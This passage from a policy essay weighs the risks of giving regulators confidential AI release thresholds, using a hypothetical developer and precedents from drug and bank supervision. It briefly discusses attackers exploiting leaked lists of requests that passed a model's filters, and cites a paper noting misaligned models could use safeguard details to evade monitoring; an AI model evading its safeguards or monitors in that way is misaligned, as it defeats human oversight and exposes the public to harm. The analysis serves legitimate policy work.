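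The American equivalent is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law reproduced in *Disclosure of confidential information generally* by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University. A federal official who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job. The act also covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work", so it probably protects a threshold that isn't a trade secret. Prosecutors seldom use the act. TRAC counts two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026, perhaps because officials rarely leak or because leaks are hard to prove.

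The act doesn't cover state employees. California's law limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know", and New York has a similar rule. But neither law's reporting section sets a penalty for an official who leaks.

An official who moves to a rival is a harder problem. To convict someone under the Trade Secrets Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The act therefore seems to offer little protection against someone who first discloses information after leaving government. Harrow could sue a former official for misusing a trade secret, but the cut-off, which is the easiest part to remember, probably isn't a trade secret and so may be the least protected.

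European law is stronger on this point, because Article 339 of the EU's main treaty binds officials to secrecy even after they leave. The European Commission regulation applies the same article to outside experts who evaluate models. It also requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but it sets no waiting period before the expert can work for a developer.

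A long ban on former officials joining developers would reduce this risk, but it would also make recruitment harder for the AI Office, which already struggles to hire. Secrecy agreements that still apply after officials leave seem the better compromise, although they can't stop a former official from giving Lowell slightly better advice because of what she knows about Harrow.

The European Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would record how officials use its model. This is sensible because a developer that could watch the tests might prepare its next model for them, but switching off the logs also removes a record that could help trace a leak.

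Agencies may share what they receive. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed adequate confidentiality arrangements. California can send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office "may consider" those risks, and it can also share internal-use summaries, which California's sharing clause doesn't mention. Each additional copy gives hackers another chance to find the information, even if the recipient has good protections.

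### Two thefts from regulators

On December 9, 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, disclosed a cyberattack. BioNTech said the attackers had accessed documents about the COVID-19 vaccine it developed with Pfizer but had not broken into either company's systems (Mezher, 2020, *EMA hit by cyberattack, Pfizer-BioNTech documents accessed*). The attackers also took documents about Moderna's vaccine, according to DW's *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021).

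The following month, some of the files appeared online. RAPS (2021), an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the security firm Yarix had found more than 33 megabytes of them on a forum. The files included internal emails from November about the assessment of the vaccines. The EMA said the attackers had altered some of the emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The agency maintained that the attack had not affected its work, and the EU authorised two vaccines within weeks of the theft.

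The altered emails suggest a danger that trade secret law doesn't address. A thief who took Harrow's file could change 98.7 percent to 89.7 percent and publish the altered version, and Harrow might have to reveal the real figure to defend itself.

The American case was much larger. According to S&P Global (2025), the breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, lasted from May 2023 to February 2025. The attackers read the mailboxes of 103 bank regulators, containing more than 150,000 emails, according to a draft letter to Congress that Bloomberg obtained and that CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident* cited.

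The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the attackers had used a service account with administrator privileges. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity on February 11, 2025, and the agency shut the account down the next day. The OCC published a brief notice on February 26 but did not tell Congress until April 8 that this was a major incident. The stolen material included information that banks had supplied for supervision.

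Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that some banks learned from the press how many emails had been stolen from the OCC. Banks regularly send the agency reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their weaknesses, and some bank officials feared that the stolen emails could guide an attacker. JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the agency information electronically, while Citigroup, which was under tighter oversight because of a consent order, continued to. The OCC's examiners could still see records at the banks' offices, but David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the agency, called the banks' decision "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC".

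A single theft can therefore damage a disclosure system beyond the loss of the files, because it makes companies reluctant to send more. The attackers also took email, which matters because a regulator could store Harrow's threshold securely and still lose it if one official emailed a copy to another.

Two thefts are too few to estimate how likely another one is. An AI developer's own copy of the threshold is also a target, so giving a regulator a copy adds to an existing risk. How much it adds depends on how well the regulator protects its copy.

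### What a leak would do

A leak of Harrow's file could let a rival such as Lowell copy its methods. Trade secret law addresses this harm, and Harrow would bear most of the loss. The public might even benefit if Lowell copied a better filter.

Lowell could also learn how low Harrow's threshold was and lower its own. Suppose Lowell has been holding back a model because its filters stop only 98.5 percent of harmful requests. It then learns that Harrow, which everyone considers careful, released a model whose filters stop 98.7 percent. Lowell's managers now have a good argument for releasing theirs. They don't need any technical detail to make that argument, so asking developers for less evidence does little to prevent this. Harrow is also unlikely to fight very hard against it, because most of the harm falls on other people.

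But if Lowell learned that its standard was the weakest in the industry, its staff might press for a stricter one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether companies worry more about losing customers or looking reckless.

The most dangerous reader is an attacker who wants to know which safeguards Harrow judged sufficient. From the 98.7 percent figure alone, an attacker can infer that roughly one harmful request in 77 gets through, at least on Harrow's test, so it may be worth trying a few hundred. The list of the 130 requests that succeeded would be far more useful, because the attacker could copy them. Harrow could fix those gaps after a leak, but it might not learn of the leak for 21 months, roughly how long the OCC's attackers had access.

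Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, could also use details of safeguards to evade them. The paper distinguishes safeguards from the training methods that shape a model's behavior. Describing training methods generally reveals no specific weakness, whereas describing a monitoring system might. This distinction seems a good way to decide which details to guard most closely.

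### An expected-loss example

Suppose a regulator can ask Harrow for its criterion alone or for the full evidence. The criterion is a few pages of numbers and rules. The full evidence also includes the test questions, the method for drawing out the model's ability, the filter settings and the 130 requests. The figures here are invented and cover only leaks of the regulator's copy.

| | Criterion alone | Full evidence |
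|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak within a year | 2% | 4% |
| Loss from copied methods | $1 million | $150 million |
| Loss from rivals lowering their standards | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss from attacks | $4 million | $400 million |
| Total loss if the file leaks | $25 million | $570 million |
| Expected loss | $0.5 million | $22.8 million |

The full evidence is more likely to leak because more officials and outside experts would handle it. The expected loss (the chance of a leak times the total loss) is about 46 times as large for the full evidence.

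Suppose the criterion alone would help the regulator prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, and the full evidence would help it prevent $30 million. After subtracting the expected losses, the criterion is worth $9.5 million and the full evidence $7.2 million, so the regulator should ask for the criterion alone.

Better security could reverse this. If the chance of the evidence leaking fell to 1 percent, the expected loss would be $5.7 million and the evidence would be worth $24.3 million. The two options break even at about a 3.6 percent chance of a leak. But if the possible loss from attacks were $4 billion instead of $400 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.5 percent. The comparison depends heavily on the damage an attacker could do, which is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate.

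Of the $22.8 million, Harrow would directly bear only the $6 million from copied methods, plus any share of the attack losses that a court made it pay. A developer's lawyers are therefore likely to talk mostly about trade secrets, even though public safety is the better reason for caution.

### Antitrust

Competitors can break antitrust law by sharing information as well as by fixing prices. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers that had given one another their latest prices on request. A release threshold isn't a price, but it can help a company predict when a rival's next model will be late. Two developers that knew each other's thresholds could also agree to delay their models together, or to keep a shared standard that was easy to meet.

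A broader version of this concern is already in court. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

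The allegation is about public statements, so it doesn't directly threaten a duty to submit thresholds to a regulator and, if anything, supports one. American law on this point punishes agreements between companies, and a company that submits a file because a statute requires it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. Confidential disclosure lets the regulator compare the industry's standards without the companies meeting. Publication would be worse in this respect, because it would give every developer the same information as private talks.

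The danger returns if the regulator passes on what it has learned. An official who tells Lowell that its cut-off is "well above the others" has revealed that Harrow's is much lower. Publishing averages doesn't entirely solve this, because two companies can each work out the other's cut-off from their average. With 5 to 15 companies this is harder, but a developer that already knows several rivals' figures could make a good guess at the rest. An official can avoid most of this by asking Lowell to justify its 75 percent on the merits, without mentioning other companies.

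### Giving different readers different detail

The usual reply to these worries is that not everyone needs the same document. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only summaries or redacted versions, and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators through the secure channels that auditors already use. Some details about a model could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

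For Harrow, this might mean that the public gets a general description, the AI Office gets the criterion and the reasons for it, and two or three named experts see the test questions and the filter settings. This protects well against copying, because few of the people who read the threshold would see the methods behind it. It also makes theft less damaging. If the regulator keeps the criterion and the evidence in separate systems, or reads the evidence only at Harrow's offices, an attacker who breaks into a mailbox should find much less.

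Some of the most useful details aren't especially sensitive. An official could learn a great deal about how seriously Harrow takes its own rules from the committee's objection and the chief executive's reply, which would be of very little use to an attacker.

The details a regulator most needs are often the ones that would do the most harm if they leaked. To decide whether 98.7 percent was close enough, an official needs to know what the 130 successful requests were. If most were vague questions about laboratory hygiene, the release was probably reasonable, but if they included working instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, Harrow should have waited. Harrow could summarise the requests, but an official who doubts its judgement has little reason to trust its summary. Somebody outside the company therefore has to read the actual requests, and that person's copy, notes and memory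 then need protection too.

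## How drug regulators handle confidential company data

Drug regulators have reviewed companies' confidential data for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees a new drug's trial data and manufacturing method, and until recently it published very little before approval. This confidentiality lets officials study the manufacturing method without revealing it to rivals, but it has also left doctors and investors knowing far less than the agency.

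### How a drug company commits itself in advance

Summit Therapeutics wants to sell ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug, in the United States. Before a company can test a new drug on Americans, it must send the FDA a plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. For a large trial, the plan names a primary endpoint, the measurement that decides whether the trial has succeeded. A separate statistical plan sets how the company will calculate the result and how strong the evidence must be. The company should finish this plan before learning which patients received the drug. It usually requires a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least this strong less than 5 percent of the time.

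In Summit's trial, the drug significantly increased how long patients lived without their cancer growing, but its effect on overall survival narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), according to secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026), an automated summary of Summit's filing to investors. After longer follow-up, the death rate was about 24 percent lower among patients on the drug, but Summit had not planned that analysis in advance.

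On November 13, 2026, the FDA sent Summit a complete response letter, which means it would not approve the application as it stood. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency would not overlook the initial failure to extend survival. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) notes that Summit pointed out that no approved treatment for these patients has shown a significant survival benefit.

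That may be a fair complaint about the standard. But Summit had known about it since at least May 2025, when it told investors that the FDA considered a significant survival benefit necessary, and it couldn't drop survival after seeing the results. Harrow's chief executive had a similar near miss, 98.7 percent against a standard of 99, and decided herself how to handle it.

A company that wants more certainty can ask for a special protocol assessment. It sends the FDA the design of a planned trial, with specific questions about the endpoints and the analysis, and the agency aims to reply within 45 days. If they agree on the design, they put that in writing. The FDA can then change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or a senior official finds a substantial scientific issue that emerged after the trial began.

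The FDA used that exception in 2013 against Amarin, which makes a heart drug from fish oil. The two had agreed on a trial to test whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the trial showed that it did. By then, trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks, so the FDA withdrew the agreement. A later trial found that Amarin's drug does prevent heart attacks. The FDA was still right that the first trial hadn't proved this, but Amarin had good reason to feel cheated.

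A drug company's application to the FDA contains full reports of its trials, including the failed ones, along with data on individual patients and details of how the company makes the drug. FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis to check the company's results.

### The confidentiality rules

Under 21 CFR 20.61, the FDA withholds trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public. The regulation defines a trade secret more narrowly than the Defend Trade Secrets Act does, requiring a direct link to the process of making a product. Trial results rarely have that link, but the FDA can withhold them as confidential commercial information. If someone requests a record that may be confidential, the FDA notifies the company, which can object. If the agency still plans to release the record, the company has a few days to go to court, according to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and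 Butler, 2026).

How much the FDA reveals also depends on the stage of the application. Under 21 CFR 314.430, it won't confirm that an unapproved application exists unless the company has already made that public. If the company has, the FDA still withholds the data, although the commissioner can release a summary of selected parts for public discussion of a specific issue. A parallel rule covers biological products such as ivonescimab.

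Much more becomes public after approval. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must publish its main review documents within 30 days, including a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Manufacturing methods generally stay secret. If AI law had a similar rule, the public would learn that an official had objected to Harrow's release, but might not learn that Harrow's own committee had also objected.

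A criminal law, 21 USC 331(j), protects trade secrets about methods or processes that the government obtained under its main food and drug powers. It forbids anyone to use them for their own advantage or reveal them outside the health department and the courts. Because the law applies to "any person", it appears to cover a former official who takes a recipe to a rival. The Trade Secrets Act covers a wider range of information but seems not to cover that former official. Harrow's cut-off isn't a method or process, so an AI law would need broader wording to protect it.

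#### Drug master files

A drug company often buys an ingredient from a supplier that keeps its manufacturing process secret. The supplier can send the details directly to the FDA in a drug master file, then give its customer a letter that lets the agency consult the file when it reviews the customer's drug. The FDA doesn't approve or reject the file. If the agency finds a fault, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the customer only that there is a problem.

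This arrangement would suit AI testing well. Suppose Harrow licensed its 200 biology questions from an outside evaluator that keeps them secret from developers. The evaluator could file the questions with the regulator and let Harrow refer to them in its submission. An official could then judge what a score of 60 percent means without Harrow or Lowell seeing the test. The drawback, which drug companies already face, is that Harrow would be responsible for a release decision based on a test it couldn't inspect.

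### What doctors and investors didn't know

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, is the best-known study of the gap between what the FDA has on file and what the public knows. The researchers used the FDA's reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and checked whether the article's conclusion matched the FDA's.

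| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article on these antidepressants would have seen 51 trials, 94 percent of them (48) apparently successful. The FDA counted only 51 percent of trials as successful. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that the drugs' effect was 32 percent larger in the published trials than in all the trials companies had submitted. The gap varied widely by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, using the FDA's data reduced the estimated effect by 10 percent for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41 percent for nefazodone.

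*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and counted 32 without an article of their own. "Not published" is a little too strong for 23 of these, which had appeared in papers that combined several trials. But those papers reported whether the drug had beaten a placebo in the individual trial for only 22 percent of the trials that had appeared nowhere else.

The FDA was not misled, because companies had confidentially given it all the trial results. That disclosure did little to help doctors choose between drugs. The agency's secrecy was not the main reason doctors lacked the full results, since companies decided what to send to journals, and Turner's team worked from FDA reviews that outsiders could obtain after approval if they knew to look.

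Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had reported 47 percent of the negative trials transparently, up from 11 percent for the older drugs.

Investors have had a similar problem with rejected drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA had access to its complete response letters, the confidential letters in which it gives its reasons for refusing approval. They compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (2015) reports that the press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons in the letters, or 14 percent. Companies issued no press release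 for 11 of the letters.

The 14 percent figure probably makes companies look worse than they were, because it counts a missing document the same as a dangerous side effect, and a short press release can't list everything. The failure to disclose deaths is much harder to excuse. Seven letters said that more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group, and only one company mentioned it.

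Companies reveal even less when the FDA refuses to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5 percent of the FDA's reasons.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI gives companies the same opportunity to be selective, since the public sees at most a company's own summary of its Model Report. An official should compare the summary with the full report. This takes a few hours and reveals no secrets, and Lurie's results suggest it would often be worthwhile.

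### Europe's publication of trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), from which hackers stole vaccine files in 2020, publishes much of what it receives. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it releases the clinical reports in a drug application after a decision on the application or after the company withdraws it. Companies can propose redactions and must justify them, but the agency decides which to accept. The agency suspended most publication under the policy at the end of 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in September 2023.

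PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health went to court to stop the European Medicines Agency from giving their reports to people who had requested them. PTC's was a clinical report on a muscular dystrophy drug, and MSD's were safety studies on a flea and tick treatment. The companies argued that courts should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. The Court of Justice's legal adviser agreed, but the Court ruled against both companies in January 2020. A company must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing them would harm its commercial interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

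Both cases arose under Regulation 1049/2001, which would also govern a request to the European Commission for Harrow's file. During an investigation, the Commission would be better placed than the EMA to withhold the file, because the Court has accepted a general presumption of secrecy for some types of investigation files, such as those in competition cases. Outside an investigation, Harrow should expect to defend its redactions passage by passage.

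### The FDA's rejection letters

The FDA has moved towards openness more recently and with less legal preparation. One of its task forces proposed publishing complete response letters in 2010, but companies objected and the agency did not adopt the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also decided against publishing them. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he later said this was because of the staff time needed for redaction, not the industry's objections.

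In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. In September, it added 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

Publishing the letters has already changed what some companies disclose. PharmaVoice reports that Ascelia Pharma first announced only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and documents for its MRI contrast agent. Days after the letter appeared, the company issued a fuller account and answered the agency's criticism that a second reading of the scans might have been biased. But publication doesn't always add much. Galderma's press release about its rival to Botox was more informative than the FDA's letter, because the agency had redacted most of the details.

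Industry lawyers object that the FDA is breaking its own rules. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) describes the policy as breaking with the agency's long practice of keeping unapproved applications confidential. In April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to Dickos and Butler, the firm counted 127 published letters on unapproved applications, at least 36 of which revealed an application that nobody had publicly acknowledged. Publishing those 36 letters looks like a clear conflict with the rule against confirming that an application exists.

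The petition also argues that the letters let competitors benefit from work they didn't pay for. A company may spend months and a great deal of money learning that the FDA won't accept a particular trial design, and a rival can now learn it from a website. The FDA agrees that other companies will learn from the letters, but considers this a benefit. The agency has the better argument when a letter helps another company avoid putting patients through a badly designed trial, but companies might invest less in risky drugs if rivals could always learn from their failures. Neither side has measured which effect is larger.

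The petition's main practical request is a modest one, that the FDA give companies notice and a chance to contest redactions, as it already does when somebody requests a record. Dickos and Butler doubt the petition's claim that this would save the agency work, but they see why it could make the redactions more accurate.

The FDA paused publication of the letters in April, posted 14 more on July 10, and then confirmed that it would continue, according to Fierce Biotech. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October that would stop treating the existence of an application as confidential. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause. But Hobbs notes that by December 2 the agency had posted the letters it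 sent in November to Summit and to Capricor, a company with a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy. The FDA is therefore still publishing the letters, though its legal basis for doing so is uncertain.

An AI law could avoid much of this fight over disclosure by stating from the start which parts of a file will become public and when. The FDA first promised secrecy, then changed its practice before changing its rules. A similar position got the government into trouble over Monsanto's data.

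### Trial results before and after registration

Some of the most striking evidence for setting a standard in advance comes from public registration rather than confidential filing. Since 2000, researchers have been able to record a trial's primary outcome on the US government website ClinicalTrials.gov before they have results. This later became standard practice for large trials.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later.

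One explanation is that researchers used to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, and registration stopped them. The later trials give this some support, because 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health. If those researchers had been free to make that measure their primary outcome, the success rate could have stayed near 50 percent.

But other things changed around 2000. Patients in later trials were more likely to be already taking statins and other effective drugs, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show added benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo, and no link between industry funding and success, which rules out two other explanations but not these. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but nobody can tell how much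 from a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, because registration arrived for nearly everyone at about the same time as these other changes.

Even if registration fully explains the study's finding, the study doesn't show that filing a plan confidentially with a regulator would work as well. Any reader of a public register can catch a switched outcome, but when the plan is confidential, that depends on an official checking.

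### How far the comparison with AI holds

Summit can't sell ivonescimab in the United States until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to send a complete file and to care what the agency counts as success. Because the FDA makes the decision, it has little need to know how much risk Summit's managers would privately have accepted. A trial's endpoint and statistical plan resemble Harrow's test, cut-off and counting rules, but the FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, while AI developers mostly make that judgement about their own models. Drug regulation is therefore good evidence that officials can hold companies to criteria written in advance, but almost no evidence about what happens when officials see a company's private standard and can't overrule it.

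Drug regulators also have better measures. Everybody agrees that living longer is good, and statisticians know how to measure survival. A score on Harrow's biology questions is only a proxy for danger, and it could be obsolete within a year. The advantage is limited, since Summit disagreed with the FDA about which measure should decide, and Amarin's case depended on whether a blood test predicts heart attacks. Still, it would be a mistake to tie an AI developer to one test for as long as a drug trial takes.

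The special protocol assessment suggests a workable compromise. Harrow would file its cut-off, its rule for counting refusals and its 99 percent pass mark before testing the model. It could change them at any time by filing a new version with a reason, and the regulator would keep the old one. An official could then see whether Harrow had lowered its pass mark before or after the filters failed to meet it. This part of the drug system transfers better than the rest because it needs neither an approval power nor an agreed measure of danger.

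Europe's practice of publishing drug trial reports transfers less well to AI. Patents still protect a drug after its reports are public, and other rules stop generic manufacturers from relying on its data for several years. AI developers have little comparable protection. But patents matter far less when a filing stays confidential. Suppliers put unpatented manufacturing methods in drug master files, presumably because they trust the FDA to keep the methods secret and would lose customers if they refused to file them.

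A leaked drug file mostly helps competitors, while the list of 130 harmful requests that got past Harrow's filters could help an attacker. Drug regulators can reasonably publish much of a file once the drug is on sale, but attackers would find Harrow's list most useful once the model is released. The regulator should keep the list secret at least until Harrow has fixed the gaps or withdrawn the model. It could publish the release criterion and the reasons for the decision sooner.

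Finally, someone has to prepare the material that becomes public. Gottlieb's explanation suggests that a small office would never do this, and the AI Office has far fewer staff than the FDA. A law could require the developer to submit a redacted version with the full one, so that officials would only have to check the redactions they found suspicious.

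## How bank supervisors use confidential access to internal models

Bank supervision is a closer comparison than drug regulation, because large banks build many of their own risk models and supervisors examine them in confidence. Banks reported lower risks when lower figures saved them money, even though supervisors had approved their models. But banks under closer supervision have taken less risk.

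### What examiners may see and what banks may repeat

A US bank can keep almost nothing from its examiners. Federal law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They can read loan files, board minutes and the code of a risk model. A bank that gives them its lawyers' advice can still withhold it from everyone else.

The examiners' findings become confidential supervisory information. This category includes examination reports, supervisory letters and information about enforcement, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 261.20*, such information "remains the property of the Board" of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. With some exceptions, a bank needs written permission from the Board's top lawyer to disclose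 it, even if the findings are favorable.

Under the Fed's definition, a document that a bank wrote for its own business isn't confidential supervisory information while the bank holds it, although the examiner's copy is. If an AI law copied this rule, Harrow could publish its 60 percent cut-off at any time, but not a letter in which an official said the cut-off was too high.

The usual reasons for this secrecy are that bankers and examiners speak more frankly in private, and that a leaked criticism could start a run on a healthy bank. The first reason also applies to AI, but the second hardly does, because Harrow's customers have no savings there to withdraw. So a law that stopped Harrow from revealing an official's criticism would need a better justification than the banking rule has. It would make more sense to stop Harrow from advertising an official's favorable letter as government approval.

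US regulators have proposed loosening the ban on banks sharing confidential supervisory information. In June 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed its first major update of these rules in roughly three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). The OCC, another bank supervisor, followed in August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that both proposals would let banks share the information with service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time. The OCC would also set a 25-year limit, after which information might lose its heightened protection (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had argued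 in January that the broad secrecy rules hinder cooperation that makes banks safer, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

The regulators have become more careful with their copies of bank information since hackers stole the OCC's email. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes procedures that let examiners read the most sensitive material at the bank, with access throughout the examination, instead of moving it onto government systems. The agencies have also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them.

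### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Regulators require more of it when a bank's loans are riskier, under international rules called the Basel accords. The first accord treated all corporate loans in good standing alike, however safe the borrower. The second lets a bank use its own risk estimates if its supervisor approves the models behind them.

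For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within the next year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that the bank would lose. The regulators' formula then turns these estimates into a capital requirement.

Suppose a bank has €1 billion of business loans, estimates that each borrower has a 0.38 percent chance of defaulting, and must hold €40 million of capital against the loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a study of German banks, reports 0.38 percent as the median estimate and calculates that raising it by 22 percent would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 percent. If the bank had estimated 0.46 percent instead, it would therefore need €45 million. The lower estimate frees €5 million of capital, enough to support another €125 million of similar loans.

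A supervisor would struggle to tell which estimate was right. If the €1 billion consists of 1,000 equal loans, the bank should expect 3.8 defaults a year on the lower estimate and 4.6 on the higher, so four defaults in a year would be consistent with either.

A bank measures its own risk, but regulators decide how much capital that risk requires. Harrow both measures the risk and sets the standard, so it could get a convenient answer by changing either, and an official would have to watch both.

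### Checking the models and planning for failure

Banks are also supposed to check their models after supervisors approve them. US guidance from 2011 asked for "effective challenge", meaning that qualified people who hadn't built a model should look for its faults. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Fed expects to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

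The new guidance is much less strict. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents, though KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about those models. American bank supervisors have decades of experience with private models, but their guidance so far doesn't cover the kind that Harrow makes.

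Bank supervisors' handling of resolution plans, often called living wills, may be a more useful example for an AI regulator. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks must periodically explain how they could fail in an orderly way through bankruptcy. Each plan has a public section that outlines the bank's main businesses and strategy, and a confidential section with the details.

The regulators publish letters giving their verdicts on the plans. In April 2016, the Fed and the FDIC jointly found deficiencies in the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. In December they restricted Wells Fargo's expansion because it hadn't fixed all of its deficiencies. Outsiders couldn't read the confidential sections, but they learned which banks had fallen short and roughly why. An AI regulator could likewise publish its opinion of the release thresholds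 in Harrow's file without publishing the file.

### Evidence that banks shade their estimates

German banks moved to the new capital rules gradually after 2007. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, and often waited for more data before approving them. So for several years, two banks could both estimate the chance that the same company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate would affect its capital requirement.

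Behn and colleagues compared banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. The loans behind the lower estimates were no safer, since their losses and interest rates were similar or higher. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew how risky the loans were. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, required capital on these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage points between estimated and actual default rates, which is large compared with the median estimate of 0.38 percent.

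When an existing borrower's loans moved to the new system, the estimate didn't change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply marked their figures down. But for loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual 2009 default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than they did for loans made in the year before it. This looks more like Goodhart's law than lying. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for hitting it. It is also harder for an examiner to catch than lying, because nobody has altered a number.

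The shortfall was larger at banks that were short of capital and where the rules let the bank estimate more of the inputs itself, as one would expect if banks were responding to the reward. Behn and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible.

The same banks also reported estimates for loans whose capital requirements didn't depend on the estimates, and those estimates lacked this bias. This is the most useful finding for AI, because it shows that banks distorted figures mainly when money depended on them. A developer that only has to show its threshold to an official gains little by distorting it. But if the law required expensive safeguards at a score of 55 percent, Harrow's staff would have a strong reason to prefer whichever testing method gave 54.

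Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. Several banks often share one large loan, and those using or preparing to use the new rules reported their risk estimates to regulators every quarter. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. Estimates of the probability of default differed by up to 1 percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted amount, and so its capital requirement, by 33 percent.

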